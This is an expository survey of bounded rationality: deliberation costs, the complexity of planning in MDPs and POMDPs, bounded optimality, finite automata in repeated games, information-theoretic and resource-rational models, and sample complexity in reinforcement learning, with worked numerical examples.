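In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good kept the aim of maximising but changed what to maximise, defining "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality, the usual kind, leaves those costs out. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with an offer of £100 for giving the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. A type I agent replies "181 and 457" at once. A type II agent considers whether to try. If it has a 2% chance of finding the factors in time, trying is worth £2 on average, so it makes sense only if the effort costs less than that.

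However, estimating the 2% also uses up some of the ten seconds. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) sets out the difficulty formally. Let U(π) be the utility of a policy π and C(π) the cost of evaluating it. The agent should then maximise U′ = U − C. But searching for the policy with the highest U′ has its own cost C′, so the agent should really maximise

$$U''(\pi) = U'(\pi) - C'(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi) - C'(\pi),$$

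and so on without end. Savage had expected trouble of this sort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked in 1967 whether his theory could make allowances for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

The regress would be harmless if each level took much less computation than the one below, since the agent could stop after a level or two and lose little. But often the higher level doesn't take much less. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a newspaper company that has from midnight to 5 a.m. to improve its delivery truck routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first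 city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third. The extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't build a good schedule by adding to a shorter one.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing up the time is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard and a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The problem becomes easy if every additional hour on a city saves less than the hour before, but many algorithms don't meet this condition because they make no progress during setup. Uncertainty about what the thinking will reveal makes the problem harder. A robot that must choose which tests to run before it acts can face an NP-hard problem even when each test is extremely simple.

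*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) considers a Mars rover that is planning its next move while a sandstorm approaches. Lin treats "think for one more step" as an action in a larger MDP, whose states combine the rover's situation with the current state of its planning program. Solving this larger MDP is harder than the original planning problem, though at most polynomially so. But Lin's proof constructs it by running the planner until it finishes, and by then the rover no longer needs to decide how long to think. Lin therefore uses an approximation that treats every opportunity to think as if it were the last. Such approximations can work well, but Russell and Subramanian see no reason to suppose that they are optimal in any sense.

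### How hard exact planning is

An agent would need none of this if it could compute the best policy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) worked out when that is feasible in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. If the agent always sees the full state, the problem is among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time, so using many processors most likely won't speed it up dramatically.

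If the agent sees only part of the state, planning for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every NP problem, and researchers think its hardest problems are even less likely than NP-complete ones to have polynomial-time solutions. If the agent sees nothing and must choose all its actions in advance, the problem is NP-complete.

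Observations make planning harder because the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen. Suppose a robot receives one of two signals after each action. A plan for ten rounds has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible histories of signals, and a plan for twenty rounds has to cover more than a million. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that even if unlimited computation went into preparing a compact summary for the robot beforehand, there is most likely no way, in general, for it to carry out the best policy with polynomial time and memory. In such cases the best policy is infeasible to run as well as hard to find.

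Settling for a nearly optimal policy doesn't help in general either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, polynomial-time methods that guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best are unlikely to exist, and for some versions of the problem they certainly don't. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* reports a 1999 proof by Madani and colleagues that no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough policy exists for a process with no fixed end.

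These are all worst cases, and a problem with more structure may be much easier. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Camara that choosing from a huge menu of combinations can become feasible when the value of a combination separates into parts. This gives a computational reason for "narrow bracketing", the habit of making each decision without regard to the others. For example, someone might hire a cleaner and then work an extra hour for less than the cleaner charges per hour. The person's home and work decisions may be inconsistent partly because considering them all together would take too much computation.

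### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian concluded that the earlier definitions optimise over the wrong things. Type I rationality picks the best actions and type II the best deliberations, but a designer can only choose a program. Their own definition has four ingredients:

- An environment E has states, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state.
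- A machine M runs a program for one time step at a time. In each step it takes in a percept, updates the program's internal state and produces an action, which may be to do nothing because the program hasn't finished.
- The set L of programs contains everything that M can run.
- A utility function assigns a number to every possible history of the environment.

The value V(l, M, E) of a program l is the utility of the history that results when M runs l in E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, each one gets a probability p(E). A program is *bounded-optimal* if it has the highest expected value of all programs in L:

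$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in L} \sum_E p(E)\, V(l, M, E).$$

The perfectly rational agent maximises the same sum over all rules of behaviour, including those that no program could carry out in time. A chess program that searched every game to the end would lose a tournament game on time before making its first move. A bounded-optimal program, however, must exist, because a computer's memory can hold only a finite number of programs. With 8 megabytes, that number is 2^(2²⁶), which has about 20 million digits, and at least one of those programs has the best expected score against a given set of opponents.

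*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) distinguishes this approach, which looks for the optimum within a restricted class, from the main alternative, which adds a penalty for resource use to the objective.

Restricting the class can change which behaviour is best, as well as how close an agent comes to the ideal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium for unlimited reasoners is to defect every time. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

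### The mail sorter worked through

The mail sorter's three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-scoring procedure that can finish in time. Russell and Subramanian also consider letters that arrive unpredictably. The sorter can then run several procedures in turn and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. If no procedure has finished by then, it scores 0.

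In the example, the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one gives no answer for the first 2 seconds, an answer worth 0.2 for the next 5, and one worth 0.5 for the last 3. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column of the table shows a case where the next letter comes after 4 or 12 seconds, with equal probability.

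| Program | Any time up to 10 seconds | 4 or 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.45 |

In the first case, running the quick procedure and then the medium one only ties with running the medium one alone. In the second case, running the quick procedure first produces an answer if the next letter comes early and leaves time for the slow procedure if the letter comes late.

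With more procedures there are too many sequences to list. But at least one of the best sequences always runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, so the designer only has to decide which ones to include. For 40 procedures that still leaves 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possibilities. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm avoids listing them by building up the best sequence for each possible finishing time. Its running time grows with the procedures' total run time multiplied by the square of their number. For 40 procedures that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, that product is 820 × 40², or about 1.3 million.

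They tested the method in a simulation with 40 such neural networks, in which slower networks read addresses more accurately. At the best operating speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. It also handled irregular arrivals better. These results assume the designer knows how accurate each network is and how often letters arrive.

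### As good as any program on a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster chip may make a different program the best. Computer scientists had already met this problem when comparing algorithms, and dealt with it by ignoring constant factors. Russell and Subramanian do the same. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine running k times as fast. Program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

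$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0.$$

For example, the best methods for sorting a list of n items take time proportional to n log n. A method that takes three times as long still qualifies, with k = 3. A method that takes time proportional to n² doesn't, because to match the best methods it would need a machine about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million.

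The extra slack makes it possible to write one program for all deadlines. Russell and Subramanian string together programs designed for known deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. For the mail sorter, no procedure finishes within 1 second, the quick procedure is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and the slow one is best for 8. The *universal program* therefore runs the quick procedure twice, then the slow one, then the best programs for longer deadlines.

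On a machine four times as fast, the two quick runs finish after 0.5 and 1 second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. The universal program has an answer worth 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, quick-then-medium has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7 seconds. So whenever the next letter arrives, the universal program on the faster machine has an answer at least as good as quick-then-medium's on the original.

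A factor of four is always enough if each piece is the best for its own deadline. Suppose the interruption comes after *t* seconds. Because the deadlines double, one of the pieces has a time budget of at least *t* but less than 2*t*. Together, that piece and all the earlier ones have a budget of less than 4*t*, so a machine four times as fast finishes them within *t* seconds. If the pieces are only asymptotically optimal, the factor is four times the largest speed-up any of them needs.

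The universal program also has to stop at the right moment. When the next letter's arrival signals the deadline, the program stops when the letter arrives. When every second has a cost, as with a waiting taxi, there is no such signal, so Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level equal to the quality that a program designed for that cost would reach. The program stops once its answer reaches that level, as in Simon's stopping rule, but here somebody has to calculate the level.

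The constant factor can hide differences that matter in practice. A post office that knows its arrival times would rather have the specially designed sequence than buy hardware four times as fast. The definition sets no upper limit on the factor, and a factor of a million would make the guarantee almost worthless.

### Someone has to find the program

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because a program's value already reflects all the time it uses, including time spent deciding what to think about. If spending a second to plan the next minute of computation raises a program's value, the best program does so. No further calculation is needed to justify that second, since the comparison between programs takes place outside the agent.

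The designer, however, still has to make the comparison. Russell and Subramanian write that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. Their algorithm for the mail sorter only arranges procedures that somebody else has supplied. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the wider search is hard when the agent sees only part of the state. Even calculating the expected reward of one small policy is at least as hard as any NP problem, and finding the best small policy is at least as hard as that.

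A designer does have some advantages over the agent. Design can take weeks, but it is done once for all the letters the machine will sort. The designer also doesn't need perfect procedures or estimates to get a good program. Russell and Subramanian prove that if each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate of its quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the program assembled from them is within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the optimum.

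An agent can also do part of the design itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) studies "work-bounded" agents, which have a fixed machine but can change what they store, such as programs, learned parameters and unfinished computations. Their budget has to cover the work of choosing what to build and keep. Russell and Subramanian had already warned that a learning agent may have no stable best program and may have to keep rewriting itself as its old program becomes obsolete.

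Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that bounded optimality only moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer. In one of their examples, an agent can take 0.6 for certain, or an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π. One tiny program always takes the first option and another always takes the second. If this is the only decision the agent will face, one of those two programs is bounded-optimal, but the designer can't tell which without knowing the digit. Bounded optimality is no more help here than Savage's theory. It becomes useful when the program must handle so many cases that it can't store the right answers.

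They also write that a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist". They offer no proof, and taken literally the claim seems too strong. For a fully specified task of limited length, one could try every program that fits in memory and keep the best. But that would take vastly more than ten hours, and a method that fits into the ten hours must use some of them to decide how to use the rest, which brings back the regress. As a claim about usable recipes, the objection agrees with the complexity results. The universal program is not a counterexample, because it is built from programs that are already close to optimal for each deadline, and somebody has to find those first.

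They also worry that the designer may run into paradoxes of self-reference. Suppose an agent can take ½ for certain, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the certain ½ and 0 otherwise. An agent that foresaw its own choice would always want to make the other one. Bounded optimality handles this case well, because a program that takes the ½ gets ½ and a program that refuses it gets 0. The difficulty returns only if the payoffs depend on a prediction of what the designer will do. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer to drop the designer and require only that an agent learn to choose well over an endless series of decisions. They can construct such agents in general, but the guarantees hold only in the limit and don't cover any particular decision.

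## Putting a price on computation, from 1985

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program for a given machine. But a firm can buy a faster computer or train its staff for longer if the results justify the expense. In the mid-1980s game theorists began to study both fixed limits on computation and charges for it, using the finite automaton, a very simple model of a computer.

An automaton has a fixed list of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the other player's last move. Suppose two automata play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. An automaton that always cooperates needs one state. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two. An automaton that punishes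 a defection with exactly three rounds of defection needs four.

### A limit on memory and a charge for it

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) limits the number of states a machine can have but does not reduce a player's payoff for using them. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and one player uses tit-for-tat. The best reply is to cooperate 99 times and defect in the last round, when no punishment can follow. This requires counting to 100. While both players cooperate, the machine receives the same input every round, so it can count only by moving to a new state each time. A machine with 99 states has run out of new ones after cooperating for 99 rounds, so it cooperates in round 100 too. Defecting earlier gains 1 but loses at least 2 in the next round. Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium if the limit on each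 machine is between 2 and 99 states. Neyman later proved in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that cooperation can survive even when both machines can count the rounds, and that only one of them needs a limit that is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead deducts a small amount from a player's payoff for every state in the player's machine, whether or not the machine ever uses it. The game has no last round, so without the deduction two tit-for-tat players would be in equilibrium. But as long as both cooperate, neither machine enters the state in which it punishes. Each player can raise its payoff by deleting that state, and the other player can then defect forever without being punished. Rubinstein proves that permanent cooperation is not a solution of this game. Reducing payoffs for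 each state of memory can therefore prevent cooperation, even though a fixed limit on memory can make cooperation possible where it otherwise wouldn't be.

Rubinstein made the price of each state infinitesimal, so players care about the number of states only when two machines earn the same. Hernández and Solan (2010), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, object that such a player would build an enormously larger machine to earn one more cent. They set a price per state that players weigh against their earnings, and let players choose their machines at random. As the price falls towards zero, cooperation becomes possible again, as does every other combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them. In these equilibria, the machines begin by punishing each other, which gives the players a reason to keep the states needed for punishment.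 The machines then play a long sequence of arbitrary moves before they start to cooperate, and reuse some states from that sequence. Neither player can easily guess which states the other reuses, so neither can exploit the reuse. Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business.

They also point out that a limit is a price that is zero up to some number of states and infinite beyond it. Neither version includes the cost of designing a good machine, which Rubinstein explicitly leaves out.

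### A single agent that pays to think

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) applies both approaches to an agent without an opponent. In the version with a charge, the agent picks a program, and its utility depends on the program's answer and the charge for running it. Suppose the agent must say whether a 12-digit number is prime. A correct answer earns 10, passing earns 1, and a program that overruns a deadline loses 10, so a correct but late answer is worth 0. If a program is always right and finishes in time with probability *r*, running it earns 10*r* on average, which is better than passing when *r* is above 0.1.

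The charge alone doesn't solve the problem of logical omniscience, because an agent that knew all of mathematics would choose a program that immediately prints the right answer. Halpern and colleagues therefore allow impossible states, such as one in which 15 is prime, and let the agent give them positive probability. The agent can then be unsure whether a number is prime or how long a program will take.

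They use the same framework to explain why people give too much weight to early evidence. Suppose a correct verdict is worth $1, each report points the right way 70% of the time, and reading a report costs 3 cents. The agent reads until one side is ahead by a certain number of reports:

| Lead at which the agent stops | Chance of a correct verdict | Average number of reports | Value after costs |
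|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | $0.67 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 3.4 | $0.74 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 6.4 | $0.73 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 9.3 | $0.69 |

The best rule is to stop at a lead of two, even though the next ten reports might all point the other way. Two people who follow this rule can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose one starts with a lead of one for "guilty" and the other with a lead of one for "innocent", and the reports point to guilty, innocent and innocent, in that order. The first stops after one report, convinced of guilt, while the second reads all three and is convinced of innocence. If reading were free, both would read on, and the order of the reports wouldn't matter.

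Charging for computation also gives value to information that Good's theorem treats as worthless. Suppose a secret is locked in a safe whose combination is a 40-digit binary number. Learning the first 20 digits tells the agent nothing about the secret, but it reduces the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million.

In the version with a limit, Halpern and colleagues give the agent a fixed number of internal states and place it in a changing world. Each round, the agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that pays 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Times switch between good and bad with probability 0.001 each round. The agent doesn't observe its payoffs, but whenever it takes the risk it sees one of four signals. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good times, and the same numbers in reverse order in bad times.

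Their automaton has a series of states, ordered from lowest to highest. In the lowest state it takes the safe option, but occasionally moves up to try the risky one. In all the higher states it takes the risky option, and it moves up a state after the first signal, down a state after the fourth, and stays put after the other two. An agent that always knew whether times were good or bad would average 0.5 per round, because times are good half the time. In experiments, an automaton with only two states averaged more than 0.15, and one with five states more than 0.4.

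Halpern and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, a ladder with enough states comes within ε of that ideal average, provided the world changes rarely enough. The time between changes must be long compared with the time the agent takes to climb down the ladder, or it will keep taking risks long after good times have ended. Changes must also happen much less often than the agent leaves the bottom rung to explore.

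### The cost of moving away from a default

A charge per state or per report needs a justification. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and colleagues derive a general form for the cost from a simple model of search. The agent has a default distribution *q* over its options, which might represent its habits. It draws an option at random from *q* and either accepts it or draws again. If it accepts a fraction *A* of draws, it needs 1/*A* draws on average.

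The cost of the search should rise smoothly as *A* falls. It should also add up over stages, so that finding one option in six costs as much as narrowing the options to half and then to a third of that half. The only cost with these properties is −(1/β) log *A*, where β is positive.

Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the agent accepts option *x* once it has drawn it. The agent then ends up choosing *x* with probability *p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)*a*(*x*)/*A*. Solving for *A*, taking logarithms and averaging over the agent's choices gives

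$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log A = -\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\log a(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

An agent accepts the options it likes more readily. Ortega and colleagues therefore define the utility of an option as U(*x*) = U\* + (1/β) log *a*(*x*), where U\* is the utility of the best option, which the agent always accepts. With this definition, minimising the cost of the search is the same as maximising

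$$F(p) = \sum_x p(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the *divergence* of the agent's choices from its default, which is zero if the agent keeps to the default and grows as it moves away. To find the best *p*, let

$$p^*(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for F gives (log Z)/β minus 1/β times the divergence of *p* from *p*\*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice rule is *p*\*.

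Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, and the default gives each a probability of ½:

| β | Probability of choosing the better option | Average number of draws | Expected utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.79 |

An agent that always chose the better option would have a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. At β = 1 it would be left with only 0.31, half of what it gets by sometimes choosing the worse option.

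1/β is the amount of utility deducted for each unit of information the agent uses. At β = 0 the deduction is infinite and the agent follows its default, and as β grows the agent approaches the ideal. Because β converts utility into units of information, its size depends on how we measure utility. If we switch from dollars to cents, the same behaviour has a β one hundred times smaller.

β corresponds to computing time only loosely. If one option in a million has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, an agent with β = 3 makes about 20 draws on average, compared with 1.9 in the example above, and still finds the good option only once in 50,000 decisions. The number of draws also measures time only for an agent that searches at random and can look up the utility of any option in a fixed number of steps. For a bet on a digit of π, moving from equal defaults to the right answer has a divergence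 of log 10, or 2.3, whether the digit is the third or the 10¹⁰⁰-th. The formula therefore charges for changing one's choice, however long it takes to work out which choice is right.

Ortega and colleagues avoid the regress of thinking about thinking by not requiring the agent to calculate the cost of computation. The agent only tries to maximise U until it runs out of resources, at a moment it can't foresee. To an outside observer, its choice looks like the solution to a problem that includes that cost.

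### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use these ideas differently, to infer how the mind works. Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, and experiments since the 1970s have shown that people systematically violate logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose applying bounded optimality to the human mind. They narrow down the possible mechanisms by assuming that people make the best use of limited time and computing power. The researcher specifies a task and the mind's limits, derives the best strategy within those limits, and compares it with what people do. For example, people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just considered, as one would expect from an efficient method that starts at that number and adjusts it step by step, if every step takes time or computing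 power.

*Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* tests how people choose when they have less time to think. In an online experiment, 99 people chose repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards and received a bonus of up to $4.00 based on one randomly selected round. Under time pressure, the options' expected rewards and uncertainty influenced their choices less, and they repeated earlier choices more often.

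This fits the divergence formula if we assume that time pressure lowers β and that the default is to repeat oneself. Purely random errors would explain why rewards mattered less, but not why people repeated themselves more. The result supports the claim that people respond to the time and effort that thinking takes. It is weaker evidence that they respond optimally, since many less efficient strategies would shift behavior in the same direction. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports a similar pattern outside the laboratory, where the time players spent on a move reflected both the benefit of thinking and the drawback of using up the clock.

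### Whether any behaviour could count as optimal

Critics worry that the theory can fit any behavior if costs can be chosen freely. Ortega and colleagues note that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. For example, if someone picks the better of our two options only 30% of the time, the formula with β = 1 fits perfectly when the person's default probability of choosing that option is 0.14.

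But the formula must then also fit the person's other choices. If the better option's utility rises from 1 to 2, the same β and default predict that the person will choose it 54% of the time. If the person still chooses it 30% of the time, that refutes the model, unless the researcher adjusts the default again. So the costs explain something only if the researcher measures them independently or keeps them fixed across tasks.

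In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) accepts that resource-rationality can't be refuted, because if anything in a person's psychology that impairs performance counts as a constraint, everyone does the best they can within their constraints. On this view, the scientific question is which constraints a person has. Fleig-Goldstein considers a series of models that starts with a perfect Bayesian who sees only part of the world. The next adds limited memory, another adds a limited supply of mental samples, and the last adds a tendency to use too few of the available samples.

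Models with fewer constraints are easier to refute. Any answer that a perfect Bayesian would give might also come from someone with a limited memory who hasn't yet faced a hard enough task. But a single answer that violates Bayes' rule refutes the perfect Bayesian model. Therefore, a researcher who starts with the most rational model and adds a constraint only when the data require it will eventually reach the true model and never abandon it. A researcher who starts by assuming a constraint that doesn't exist may never find evidence against it. To keep the theory from becoming empty, Fleig-Goldstein identifies a constraint by the conditions in which errors occur, such as lists above a certain length, rather than by the errors themselves.

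This is a good reason to try the more rational model first, but it guarantees success only in the long run and only for models that form a nested series. For example, it doesn't help us decide whether to start with limited memory or limited energy. It also doesn't seem to help us choose β, because any finite set of choices has nonzero probability under every value of β, so no value is ever strictly refuted. And if using too few samples counts as a constraint, "resource-rational" includes misusing resources. The argument then supports a research method, but not Lieder and Griffiths's stronger idea that people use their resources well.

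### Whether to approximate the ideal at all

Many resource-rational models start from the ideal Bayesian answer and ask how a limited mind would approximate it. Davis argues in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that this isn't always the best use of limited resources. Approximation can be as intractable as exact calculation, and simple non-Bayesian rules sometimes do better with the same resources.

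Some models also assume that the mind can draw samples from the correct Bayesian posterior with a fixed amount of computation per sample, which may leave out most of the computation. Suppose someone flips a coin, rolls a three-sided die after heads or a six-sided die after tails, and tells us only that the roll was 1. We can sample how the coin landed by simulating the flip and roll until the roll is 1, which takes four attempts on average. With ten separate coins and ten rolls that all came up 1, simulating all ten together takes about a million attempts on average to produce a single sample.

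*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* makes this difficulty precise. In the umbrella example, a walker who always carries an umbrella gets at least 70% of the best achievable expected utility, whatever the forecast says. (The theorem needs positive utilities, so being soaked has to be worth slightly more than 0.) Suppose the walker knows exactly how each forecast is produced but has to work out what it implies about rain. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time rule can guarantee even 71% after every forecast from every possible source. This is a worst-case result. If the walker accepts a small chance of failure and the number of possible forecasts is small enough, sampling can get as close to the best expected utility as the walker likes.

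Lieder and Griffiths can reply that their definition does not require an approximation to the ideal. If a simple rule performs better than approximate Bayesian reasoning with the same computational resources, the simple rule is the resource-rational one. Davis's objection therefore applies to how researchers build their models, and the proposed remedy is to optimise both how a mind represents a task and how it calculates. For example, to predict where a shopper will walk next, an observer could memorise a typical route or work out what the shopper wants to buy. The memorised route needs less computation but is useless at an airport, whereas knowing that the shopper likes hamburgers helps in both places.

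The reply also makes optimality harder to establish, since the best strategy now has to beat every alternative and not just other approximations. Evolution or learning must also have found that strategy. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the general problem of adapting towards resource-rational solutions is itself intractable. Evolution may still have found good strategies for the particular problems people face, but researchers can't assume those strategies are the best possible.

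## How much experience an agent needs, from 1998

Even an agent with unlimited computing power makes mistakes in a world whose rules it doesn't know. Our delivery robot gains from attempting deliveries on a low battery only if more than three quarters of them succeed. If it doesn't know the success rate, it has to try some to find out, and it loses reward if the rate is lower than that. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards how to act, try to work out how many such mistakes are unavoidable.

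### Known and unknown states

Until the late 1990s, theorems about learning in general MDPs described only what happens in the limit. They showed, for example, that an agent's estimates become correct if it visits every state infinitely often. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002; first presented in 1998) proved that a finite amount of experience is enough for an agent to come within ε of the best achievable reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of actions and amount of computation the agent needs are both polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε, 1/δ, the largest reward and a time T.

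The bound has to include T because some rewards take a long time to reach. Suppose a state gives no reward, and each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving the agent to a state that gives a high reward forever. Even an agent that knows this must wait 1,000 steps on average. Without discounting, the bound therefore compares the agent only with policies whose average reward settles within T steps. With a discount factor γ, T is roughly 1/(1 − γ), since later rewards hardly count.

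Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), divides states into known and unknown. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action often enough to estimate the results accurately, the state becomes known. In a known state, the agent makes one plan to earn as much reward as possible without leaving the known states, and another to maximize its chance of reaching an unknown state within T steps.

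At least one of these plans must be useful. Suppose the best policy would earn an average reward of 0.8 per step over the next T steps, but the best plan within the known states would earn only 0.6. The best policy must then get at least 0.2 of its average from runs that enter an unknown state. If no state gives a reward above 1, such runs must have a probability of at least 0.2, so the exploration plan has at least that chance of reaching an unknown state. The agent can therefore either earn nearly the maximum or make progress in exploring, and it has nothing left to explore after a polynomial number of visits.

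Early losses hardly affect an agent's long-run average reward if rewards are not discounted. With discounting, early rewards count most, and the agent can't make up for what Kearns and Singh call its "youthful mistakes". For the discounted case, they guarantee only that the agent eventually stops in some state with a policy that is nearly optimal from there on.

### Counting the bad steps

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to every state the agent visits. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, state Kakade's exact version of sample complexity, which is the number of steps *t* at which

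$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t) - \varepsilon.$$

Here V\* is the best achievable value from the current state, and the left-hand side is the value of continuing with the algorithm. Strehl and colleagues call an algorithm efficient if, with high probability, this number is polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). Its memory and computation per step must also be polynomial. The number doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life, but the bad steps can come at any time, and the definition doesn't limit how bad each one is.

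Kakade proved an upper bound on the number of samples an agent needs that grows with S²A, and a lower bound that grows with SA. A complete world model, meaning an estimate of every transition probability, has S²A numbers, so the gap between the bounds left open whether an agent must learn such a model to act well. Strehl and colleagues answer with Delayed Q-learning, which stores only one estimated value for each action in each state and needs a number of samples that grows with SA. They compare it with R-MAX, which builds a model and assumes that every unfamiliar state gives the maximum reward, so the agent can follow a single plan to both explore and collect reward.

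| | Order of the bound | 1,000 states, 10 actions, ε = 1, γ = 0.9 | The same with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 10¹³ | 10¹⁹ |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 10¹² | 10²⁰ |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Learning without a model takes less experience at the shorter horizon but not at the longer one, at least according to these bounds.

### Sampling from a simulator

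An agent in the world has to travel to a state before it can learn about it. To study the statistical problem alone, researchers give the agent a simulator that it can query at any state and action. Each query returns one random next state. The number of queries the agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, were the first to give upper and lower bounds of this order, for the closely related task of estimating the value of every action.

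An example similar to one in Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, shows why the number of observations needed grows with the cube of the horizon. Suppose a machine pays 1 a day until it breaks, and it survives each day with probability *p*. Its value is 1/(1 − γ*p*). With γ = 0.9, changing *p* from 0.900 to 0.901 raises the value by 0.025. With γ = 0.99, changing *p* from 0.990 to 0.991 raises it by 2.6, about a hundred times as much, so the agent needs an estimate of *p* a hundred times as accurate. That would normally take 10,000 times as many observations, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. But when *p* is close to 1, nearly all observations are the same and the estimate varies less, which reduces the number needed by a factor of about ten. A horizon ten times as long therefore requires about 1,000 times as many observations.

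With 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, the formula gives these numbers:

| γ | Largest possible value | Queries per state and action | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | 10⁷ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁰ |

Part of the increase comes from a stricter target, since an error of 1 is 10% of the largest value in the first row but only 1% in the second. If we allow an error of 10% in both, the second total falls to 10⁸.

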